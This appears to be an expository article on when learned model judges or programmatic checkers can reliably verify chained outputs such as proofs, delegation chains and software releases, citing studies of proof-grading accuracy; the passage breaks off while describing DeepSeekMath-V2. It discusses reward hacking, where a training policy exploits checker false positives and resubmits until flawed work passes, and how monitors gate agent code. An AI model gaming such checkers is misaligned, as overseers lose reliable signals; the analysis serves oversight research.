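# Learned Judges and Programmatic Checkers for Chained Validity Conditions in AI Oversight

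## What is a chained validity condition, and what can check one?

A chained validity condition is a requirement that an output meets only if every link in a sequence holds and each link fits the next. A mathematical proof has this form because each step must follow from the steps before it. A grant of access that passes from one person or program to another also has this form, as does the path from source code to a released program. AI systems now write proofs and software and act under authority that people delegate to them, so their developers need automatic ways to tell valid outputs from invalid ones. A program can check an output against fixed rules, or a trained model can read and judge it. There is much research on how to choose between the two for mathematics and code, but little for credentials and records of software's origin.

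### A software release

Consider a company that lets an AI agent prepare its software releases. The company accepts a release only if four documents come with it:

1. A delegation, in which the manager responsible for the product gives a named reviewer authority to approve changes to its code.
2. An approval, in which the reviewer signs off on one particular version of the code.
3. A build record, in which the build service (the system that turns source code into a runnable program) lists the version it started from and the program that came out.
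4. A proof that the program has some property the company cares about, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area.

The documents must pass seven tests. Four check individual documents: the signatures must be genuine, the delegation must still be in force, the build record must be accurate and the proof must be correct. The other three check that neighbouring documents match. The person who signed the approval must be the one the delegation names, the build service must have used the approved version, and the proof must cover the program in the build record.

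Suppose the reviewer approves version A on Monday. On Tuesday a developer makes a small change, producing version B. The build service builds B, and the proof covers the program built from B. The delegation is in force, the reviewer's signature is genuine, the build record is accurate and the proof is correct. The release is still invalid, because the approval is for version A and nobody with authority approved version B. Someone who inspects the four documents one at a time will find nothing wrong.

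Code-hosting services have a setting for this case. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the set of changes the reviewer approved. If the project's owners turn the setting on, GitHub cancels the approval as stale when that set changes. The set can change without any new work by the author, for instance when someone merges a related change into the target branch. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting because, without it, an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. The strictest level of SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for securing software production, also requires approval to cover the final revision, and does not let an approval for one repository and branch carry over to another.

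These rules work because each version has an exact identifier. In Git, a common version-control system, the identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short string that Git computes from the contents and that changes if they do. Two documents refer to the same version only if they include the same hash.

Other chains have the same structure with different links. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for AI agents that delegate tasks to one another, defines a delegation chain by three conditions. The chain starts with a human user, the recipient of each delegation issues the next, and each delegation contains the hash of the one before it. Some conditions involve more than neighbouring links. In *AgentCap* (2026), another authorization design, an agent may pass on only part of its own authority, and a chain is valid only if all its delegations are valid at the same moment. The checking program therefore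 repeats every test at each request instead of relying on stored results.

### The two jobs of a checker

A checker is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output. Many papers call it a "verifier". AI developers use checkers to supply the reward in reinforcement learning and to monitor systems already in use.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the procedure to a short cycle: sample several answers to each question, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, scores each answer against the others in its group. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,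 write it, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the policy samples *G* responses to one prompt, the checker gives response *i* a reward *rᵢ* of 1 or 0, and the response then receives the value

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes responses with a positive value more likely and responses with a negative value less likely.

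Suppose the prompt asks the agent to prepare a release, the policy produces eight bundles of documents, and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted bundle receives a value of about +1.73 and each rejected bundle about −0.58. If the checker accepted all eight or none, every value would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

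If one of the two accepted bundles contains the stale approval, it also receives +1.73, the same as the valid one. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Over many steps, the measured reward can rise while performance on the intended task stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking.

A monitor checks outputs or actions of a deployed system and flags or blocks some of them. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe such a monitor for code that AI agents write. Both work at JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, and their paper presents a design without reporting on its use. After an agent's work has produced a code change, a component outside the agent's control signs a record of the sessions behind it. Before the change moves to its next stage, such as deployment, a gate fetches the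 record and checks the signature against a list of authorized signers. The gate also looks up the actual change independently, compares it with the change named in the record, and recomputes the hash of every session log that the record cites. If the record is missing or any of these tests fails, the gate blocks the change. For other breaches of company rules, it can also raise an alert or pass the case to a person. Comparing the named change with the actual one is a test of fit, the kind of test that the stale approval fails.

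If a monitor wrongly accepts a release, one bad release goes out, but the same error by a checker during training also changes the model that will write later releases.

### Learned judges

A learned judge is a trained model that evaluates outputs. The most common reward model, as Lambert describes it, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. It gives each response a single score, and training adjusts the scores so that the preferred response tends to score higher. If the two scores are *r₁* and *r₂*, the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first response is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r₁* − *r₂*)). Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change this estimate, so the score has no natural zero, and a developer who wants the model to accept or reject a release has to choose a threshold.

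An outcome reward model learns from responses labeled right or wrong according to their final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled right. A process reward model learns from examples with a label for every step, often −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. It predicts whether each step is correct given the prompt and all the earlier steps, which matches the structure of a chain more closely. The developer must still decide how to combine the step scores into a verdict on the whole chain.

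A language model can also act as a judge without special training. The developer writes instructions, supplies the material and asks the model to explain its assessment before giving a verdict in a fixed format. The model might read the four release documents, write that the approval refers to version A and the build record to version B, and then reject the release. Such a judge can process almost any input, including an approval given in an informal email.

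### Programmatic checkers

A programmatic checker applies fixed, written rules. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. In Lambert's example, the task is to sum the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals 77. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected values. Lambert's tests check that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

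A proof kernel decides whether a formal proof is correct. It is the small core of a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs in a formal language. *What is the kernel?*, which describes the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, explains why it is kept small. Lean's many conveniences for writing proofs could all contain bugs, but Lean translates every finished proof into a minimal language that the kernel checks separately. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel.

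An access-rule engine takes structured data and a set of rules and returns a decision. Kainan and Hershman's examples of suitable rules check whether a record names an owner, whether the AI model is on an approved list, and whether a person reviewed the change. A signature check establishes that the holder of a particular key signed this exact content. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) notes that this verifies where a piece of software came from but does not guarantee its quality.

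*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes proof-carrying authorization, in which whoever requests access must supply credentials and a logical derivation showing that the credentials permit the request. A trusted program checks the derivation but does not have to search for one, and the requester does not need to be trusted. The same division of labour suits AI systems, because a model can put any amount of effort and guesswork into constructing a chain while a much simpler program checks the result.

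### Errors and specifications

A false positive is an invalid output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a valid output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of invalid outputs accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of valid outputs rejected. Accepting the stale approval is a false positive. A checker that compares version identifiers character by character produces a false negative when the approval gives a shortened hash and the build record gives the full one. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar error in arithmetic, where a matcher treats "0.5" as different from "1/2".

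A checker is sound if everything it accepts is valid (no false positives) and complete if it accepts everything that is valid (no false negatives). Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects every release is sound and one that accepts every release is complete. A program that correctly performs only the four single-document tests is complete, because every valid release passes them, but it is unsound, because the stale approval passes them too.

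All these terms depend on what counts as valid, which someone has to decide. Gupta and Joshi separate the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the checker gives, and observe that the intended reward already involves a choice. A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the designer cares only about final answers, but a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning. A chained condition requires every link to be valid, so a checker that looks only at the end of the chain tests a different condition.

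A programmatic checker tests only what its formal specification states. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about access rules. If the encoded rule departs from the organization's intended policy, a valid proof can accompany a decision that the organization would have refused. In the release example, if the specification lists only the four single-document tests, the program can be sound and complete relative to that specification and still accept the stale approval. Adding a rule that the version in the approval must equal the version in the build record fixes this.

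That rule needs two fields to compare. If the reviewer's approval is an email that reads "looks good now, go ahead", a person or a language model has to work out which version the reviewer meant and enter its hash. Translating an ordinary-language claim into a form that a program can check is called formalization, and either translator can make mistakes. If the translator enters version B's hash when the reviewer had only looked at version A, the comparison succeeds and the program accepts an invalid release.

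Some claims cannot be translated into a programmatic check at all. Kainan and Hershman give the example of a code change that must match a requirement written in prose, which cannot be verified by comparing two fields. Their design sends such questions to a learned judge that reads the session logs. A program alone would return no usable verdict on them, which would lower its coverage, the share of cases on which it returns one.

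## Why might a learned judge fail on unfamiliar chains?

A learned judge returns a verdict on almost any chain, including one longer than anything in its training data or one that combines familiar links in a new way. Researchers have given several reasons to distrust its verdicts on unfamiliar chains. Small error rates at individual links can compound over a long chain. A model with a fixed number of layers may be unable to follow a long sequence in one pass. Models that learned short compositions have often failed on longer ones. Learning theory also guarantees little once the chains start to change in response to the judge. These arguments vary in strength, and some are much weaker when a chain states every intermediate result.

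### How errors at single links add up

Suppose a judge examines each link separately and accepts a chain only if every link passes. Let *f* be the probability that it raises a false alarm on a valid link, and *m* the probability that it misses an invalid one. If errors at different links are independent, the judge accepts a valid chain of *n* links with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. It accepts a chain with exactly one invalid link with probability *m*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹, because it must miss the invalid link and raise no false alarm on the other *n* − 1.

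With *f* = 0.02, *m* = 0.1 and a chain of 50 links, the judge accepts 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of valid chains, and 0.1 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 3.7%, of chains with one bad link. So a judge that correctly accepts 98% of valid links rejects nearly two thirds of valid chains at this length. Its false positive rate falls as chains get longer. At five links it would accept 9.2% of chains with one bad link, because a shorter chain has fewer valid links that it could reject by mistake.

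Few developers would keep a judge that rejects most valid work. To accept 90% of valid 50-link chains, the judge needs a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per link. Lowering the threshold for acceptance is the easy way to reach that rate, but it also lets more bad links through. If that raised *m* to 0.3, the judge would accept about 27% of the chains with one bad link.

Even a 3.7% false-acceptance rate is high when a policy can try repeatedly. If the policy keeps submitting chains with one bad link, and the judge's errors are independent across attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.037)ᵏ. This chance exceeds 50% at 19 attempts and 95% at 80, and a training run samples far more attempts than that.

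Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge might misread an unusual notation, raising false alarms throughout the chains that use it and none elsewhere. In the extreme case, 2% of chains trigger a false alarm at every valid link and the rest trigger none. The judge then accepts 98% of valid chains instead of 36%, and about 9.8% of chains with one bad link instead of 3.7%. Errors can also repeat across attempts. A policy that keeps making a kind of mistake the judge always catches will never be accepted, but if there is another kind the judge always misses, nearly every attempt with that mistake may be accepted. The average miss rate is then a poor guide to what happens once the policy finds that mistake.

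Existing measurements don't fit simple compounding well. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) plots language models' accuracy at checking proofs against proof length. The best models stay above 80% at every length shown, and even a weaker group declines only modestly. Most of these proofs are short, so they are weak evidence about chains of 50 links, but the paper reports the same pattern on a harder task with considerably longer proofs.

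### How much a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's representation with information from other tokens. The number of layers is fixed, so a judge that gives its verdict in one pass performs the same number of successive steps for a chain of five links as for a chain of five hundred.

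A learned judge might fail on a chain if each result depends on the one before. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied a task in which the model looks up a value in one table, uses it to look up a value in the next, and so on through *L* tables. They proved that a decoder, the common type of transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, cannot do the task with *L* layers unless its size grows as a power of the input length. With *L* + 1 layers, a far smaller model is enough.

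Earlier results of this kind depended on unproven conjectures. They show that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Theorists believe that many inherently sequential problems are outside this class. Making the model wider helps little, since *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers stay in TC⁰ even if their width grows polynomially with input length.

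The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not depend on an unproven conjecture, but it is asymptotic and excludes almost nothing at practical sizes. It applies when the product of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the numerical precision in bits is at most *n* raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where *n* is the number of tokens and *L* is the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, which any real model exceeds. The theorem's proof also uses prompts that list the tables in reverse order of use, whereas proofs and delegation records usually put the first link first.

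Writing out its reasoning lets a model get past this limit, because it can read intermediate results back as input, and each written token gives it another pass through all its layers. Chen and colleagues show that a transformer with a single layer can handle all *L* tables if it writes down *L* intermediate results. The amount of writing has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little power, while a linear number adds much more. Extra depth can replace some of the writing. For one family of compositional questions that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve, *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives two solutions, one with logarithmic depth and one with *n* written tokens. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model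 that runs the same layers a variable number of times, so its depth can grow with the problem.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that reasoning models prompted to act as judges sometimes repeated themselves, looped or never finished, which lowered their accuracy.

All these theorems are about computing the end of a composition, but a judge often has an easier job. If the chain's author has written down every intermediate value, the judge can test each link separately. For example, it can check whether the third table maps the stated second value to the stated third value. The tests don't depend on each other, so a model can do them all in the same few layers and then combine the results. In the software release, the judge can compare the version in the approval with the version in the build record without working through earlier documents.

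The depth argument applies again when intermediate values are missing. Suppose a manager delegates "everything I can do except deleting records", and the manager's own authority came from a similar grant. The judge then has to work out what each person could do before it can check the next delegation. A proof that skips steps creates the same difficulty. A developer who wants a fast one-pass judge can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the policy to write out every intermediate value, although a program can often compare those values too if they are in fixed fields.

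### Experiments on composition

A transformer does not necessarily learn to compute everything it could in principle. Most experiments on composition test models that solve problems, so their results apply only partly to judges.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a task that involved choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. Without special training, ChatGPT correctly answered 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications, and GPT-4 answered 59%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the kind of problems it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Neither training it to write out the intermediate steps nor training it for far longer fixed this.

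Two further findings suggest that the models were matching patterns. The test problems a model solved shared whole sub-calculations with the training data more often than the ones it failed. In multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps. All three models are long out of date, so these scores don't show how well current systems would do.

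Dziri and colleagues also argued that solvers' errors compound. If each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a wrong value is corrected by luck with probability at most *c*, the probability *sₙ* of a correct value after *n* steps satisfies *sₙ* ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*)*sₙ*₋₁ + *c*. This bound falls exponentially towards *c*/(*c* + *ε*), which is close to zero if lucky corrections are rare. A solver carries each error into the next step, but a judge that reads a fully written chain starts from the stated value at every link, so a mistake about one link need not affect its verdict on the next.

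Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact linked two entities, as in "Barack's wife is Michelle", and the model had to combine two facts to answer a question in one pass. During training, the team showed the model 5% of the facts only individually, never as part of a combination.

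For the other 95%, the model at first only memorized. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it was almost perfect on them. On combinations of the facts set aside, it showed no improvement even after 2 million steps. The team examined the network and found that it looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Training had not required it to store a second copy of the set-aside facts in the upper layers, so the second lookup could not find them. A judge could fail in the same way if it must recall a theorem or an access rule from memory at a point in a chain where training never called for it. This failure is less relevant when the documents the judge reads contain all the facts.

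Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on fragments of two to six connected items, mixed with irrelevant items, and tested them on complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 items. With no example in the prompt, the models rarely produced a whole chain correctly. One worked example sharply raised their success if the training fragments were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain.

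The models failed at choosing which item came next. When Yin and Wang supplied a correct chain up to some point and asked only for the next value, the models were accurate even on chains they had never seen in full. A judge gets the order of the links from whoever wrote the chain, so its task resembles the part the models did well.

A chain's unfamiliarity may matter more than its length. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to select the premises that a logical inference needs, and left either the longest or the shortest inferences out of the training data. Accuracy fell slightly on unseen longer chains but substantially on unseen shorter ones. Models that had trained on short chains handled them almost perfectly, so these chains were hard only because they were unfamiliar.

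Some trained networks work at every length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) trains small network blocks beside language models, using only yes-or-no answers to questions about how people in a text are related. Each trained block amounts to a finite table, and two finite computations on the table determine whether the block answers correctly for inputs of every size. A learned component can therefore have a guarantee as strong as a program's, at least when it is small and its task is narrow, but nobody has a comparable check for a general language model acting as a judge.

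Few studies train a judge on short chains and then test it on longer ones. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) comes close. It trains models to label statements true or false, using statements with proofs up to the median length, and tests them on statements with longer proofs. But these models receive only the statement, with no proof to check.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to check solutions to two tasks, sorting a list of words and joining the words' last letters. The training lists had two to four words, and the test lists had five or six. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the judge picked the one it rated best. With a judge that reasoned in writing, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as with a perfect judge. A judge that answered only "Yes" or "No" did about as well as an ordinary scoring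 model or slightly better, but clearly worse than the judge that reasoned in writing.

The same team trained judges on grade-school mathematics and tested them on high-school competition problems, where the writing judge raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. In one of their examples, a customer buys two streaming services at $10 each with a 20% discount, and the proposed solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. The one-pass model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, and the writing judge scored it 0.0015.

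These results favour judges that write out their reasoning, as the depth argument predicts, but the test was mild because the longest lists had only two more words than the longest training lists. Picking the best of several solutions also requires only good ranking, and a judge can rank well while accepting many invalid outputs. Nobody seems to have trained a judge on chains of five links and tested it on chains of fifty, or run a similar test on delegations or build records.

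Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts may not teach it to check links either. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed models that write intermediate steps but are rewarded only for the final answer. In their analysis, training reinforces a choice at a step if making it raises the model's chance of final success, and suppresses it if making it lowers that chance. Their theorems are about solvers, but a judge rewarded only for its final verdict is in the same position. If reading the links carelessly produces the right verdict as often as reading them carefully, the reward doesn't favour careful reading.

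### What a good training record guarantees

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) derives what a judge's success on its training data implies about new proofs. In this framework, the judge reads a problem and the steps so far, then decides whether the latest step follows. It accepts a proof if it approves every step. The learner starts with a finite collection of |*H*| candidate judges, one of which is perfect, and a sample of random proofs in which an expert has marked the first faulty step. It chooses any candidate that makes no mistake on the sample.

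A candidate that errs on at least a fraction *ε* of all proofs gets through *N* random proofs without a mistake with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore at most |*H*|(1 − *ε*)ᴺ. This falls below a chosen level *δ* once

*N* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.01, a sample of 1,847 proofs is enough. The error rate is for whole proofs, so it already includes any compounding across steps. For infinite collections of limited complexity, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the maximum proof length. Long chains are therefore not a major obstacle if the judge trains on chains like the ones it will later see.

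That condition fails when whoever writes the proofs responds to the verdicts. A model told that its seventh step is faulty will replace that step and resubmit until a proof passes. The revised proofs no longer come from the distribution that produced the sample, so the guarantee no longer applies. Balcan and colleagues observe that the judge's own feedback may cause this shift. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts.

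They therefore consider a stricter goal, in which the judge must reject every faulty proof on most problems, whatever the proof's origin. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and the learner receives all of them, the same sample size as before is enough, because the learner can treat every departure from those proofs as an example of a fault. If each problem has many correct proofs and the learner sees one at random, the sample may have to grow in proportion to |*H*| itself.

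In the paper's constructed example, all possible proofs of one problem fall into |*H*| groups. Every group is correct except one, and the learner doesn't know which one. Each candidate judge rejects a different group and accepts the rest. A correct proof in the sample shows only that its own group is correct. After |*H*|/4 examples, at least three quarters of the groups are still untested, and a judge that accepts half of the correct proofs has to accept proofs from at least a third of those untested groups. It therefore accepts a faulty proof with probability at least one third. With 2²⁰ candidates, a judge learned from 262,144 examples would still have at least this chance of error.

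Structure in the candidates can prevent this worst case. Suppose there are *n* axioms, and each candidate accepts only proofs that use a particular subset of them. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but the required sample grows only in proportion to *n*, because the learner can collect the axioms that appear in correct proofs and reject any proof that uses another. It has then learned a list of permitted steps, which a program could apply just as well.

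*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires the proofs to be random. They arrive one at a time, in any order an adversary chooses, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first faulty step. Accepting a faulty step and rejecting a correct one both count as mistakes. If the judge follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 2²⁰ candidates it makes at most 20 mistakes.

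A judge that must never accept a faulty step can accept only steps that every remaining candidate rule accepts. In the worst case, each wrong rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the judge may make 1,048,575 wrong rejections before it learns the rule. But by the paper's general bound, a judge that may make one false acceptance needs at most 1,447 mistakes in total to learn the rule, and one that may make two needs at most 184.

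Wrong rejections do less damage when the generator can try again. A model that finds a correct next step half the time has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. If a judge screens every step, the model can retry each one until the judge accepts it or the model reaches a retry limit. Balcan and colleagues show that the rate of faulty finished proofs then depends on the judge's false acceptances, while wrong rejections mainly cause extra tries and unanswered problems.

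They also prove that the source of the training data matters. Suppose a developer trains the judge on transcripts of an expert checking a model's work, and the model tends to propose a particular faulty step whenever someone rejects one of its correct steps. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the transcripts almost never contain that fault, and the judge doesn't learn to catch it. In use, the judge occasionally rejects a correct step, and may then accept the unfamiliar faulty step that follows. Training the judge on proofs the model writes in response to the judge's own verdicts avoids this problem, but someone has to label those proofs.

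Both papers assume that one of the candidates is perfect and that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. An approval that reads "looks good now" may violate the second assumption, because its meaning can depend on a conversation outside the chain.

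## How well do language models check long arguments?

Most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics contests, because experts have graded many contest proofs and researchers can compare a model's verdicts with theirs. There seem to be no comparable tests on delegations or build records. Language models agree with experts on most contest proofs, but they accept some flawed ones. The damage from those errors depends heavily on what proportion of the proofs are valid. Most of the models studied are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so current error rates may be lower.

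### Agreement with human graders

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose errors that would lose a particular number of points under a marking scheme. Human experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

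The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ*) / (Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*)

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is how often one grader gives grade *i* and the other gives *j*, and *Eᵢⱼ* is how often this would happen if their grades were unrelated. The weight *wᵢⱼ* is proportional to (*i* − *j*)², so a seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts scored 0.76. None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without those two documents, the best model scored 0.53.

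With the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro graded 1.38 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.62 points too low. Another procedure raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. The model first writes an argument for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, giving more ratings to grades that have done well so far. The procedure needs a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have.

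Many uses of a judge need only a pass-or-fail verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on three collections of Olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by experts. The judges saw no reference solutions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. A judge that accepts everything would score 50%. The six models scored between 76.6%, for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B, and 87.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

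The instructions could matter more than the choice of model. A strict prompt demanding a step-by-step check made the models reject many valid proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Small models gave less consistent verdicts when asked about the same proof three times.

The small models' extra errors were mostly false positives. On average, they accepted flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only about one point. Naik and colleagues found that judges commonly either repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and so didn't notice the gap. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial.

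The team then combined 12 calls to the same model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. With this method, the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in one collection and rejected 14% of the valid ones. The team had used part of that collection to choose the prompts, so results on new proofs might be worse.

Small models can match large ones when given a reference solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a correct solution alongside each candidate proof. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel tried a rule that passes a proof only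 if three inexpensive models all pass it. The rule accepted 77.7% of the proofs that experts had passed, but experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs it accepted.

Training also helps. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on more than 18,000 labelled proofs. This raised its accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6% on the same proofs.

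A judge can be fairly accurate without checking any mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used collection of graded proofs whose human graders are right about 90% of the time. They wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if it contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than others, separate their sections with hyphens.

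Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a judge by reinforcement learning on human labels. On recent contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the judge on solutions with a known final answer, half of them right and half wrong. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which was within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognize stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

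### Research mathematics

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested judges on material closer to real research. It takes lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem, from new papers and adds the definitions each one needs. In the first round, in September 2025, each model wrote proofs of the lemmas and then judged its own proofs. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

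With only 10 to 20 proofs per model, the differences between the three models mean little. The paper reports no matching figure for rejected proofs, so the judges may also have rejected many valid ones.

Experts haven't checked the later rounds, but the judges disagree so much that some of them must often be wrong. In the April 2026 round, GPT-5.5 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas. As a judge, GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of these proofs and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79, so they disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time.

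### When valid proofs are rare

Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard Olympiad problems, all written by a weaker model, GPT-OSS. Every proof was wrong, so the seven that GPT-5 accepted were all mistakes, even though its accuracy was 85.4% (41 out of 48; the paper prints 87.2%).

Suppose a share *π* of proofs is valid, and a judge accepts a share *r* of the valid proofs and a share *a* of the invalid ones. The share of its acceptances that are valid is then

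*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*a*).

GPT-5's result gives *a* = 7/48, or about 14.6%. The test had no valid proofs and so gives no value for *r*, but suppose GPT-5 accepts 95% of them. For 1,000 proofs, the results would be:

| Valid proofs among 1,000 | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of acceptances that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 73 | 87% |
| 100 | 95 | 131 | 42% |
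| 10 | 9.5 | 144 | 6% |

The judge's overall accuracy is between 85% and 91% in every row. But when fewer than about 13% of the proofs are valid, most of the proofs it accepts are invalid. This happens with hard training problems, which the policy rarely solves.

The value of *a* is uncertain. A 95% interval for 7 out of 48 is about 7% to 27%, and the real uncertainty is larger because proofs of the same problem may share the same mistakes.

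The first round of LemmaBench shows the same effect with a much lower error rate. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its own proofs, and experts rejected 17% of the accepted proofs they reviewed. If that sample was typical, GPT-5 wrongly accepted only about 2% of all its proofs, but these made up a sixth of its acceptances.

Repeating the judgement may not help. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither a majority vote nor a correct solution in the prompt solved the problem. If GPT-5's errors had been independent across attempts, a majority vote over five attempts would have accepted only about 2.5% of invalid proofs, or roughly one of the 48, so GPT-5 must have repeated many of its mistakes. In their other tests, a judge often found the error in at least one of several attempts, but a majority vote discards that finding if the other attempts miss it.

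### DeepSeekMath-V2

The best evidence for learned judges comes from a system that gives weight to such minority objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs without reference solutions, then used its verdicts as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and then give one of these scores. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier's reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, as long as its answer follows the required format.

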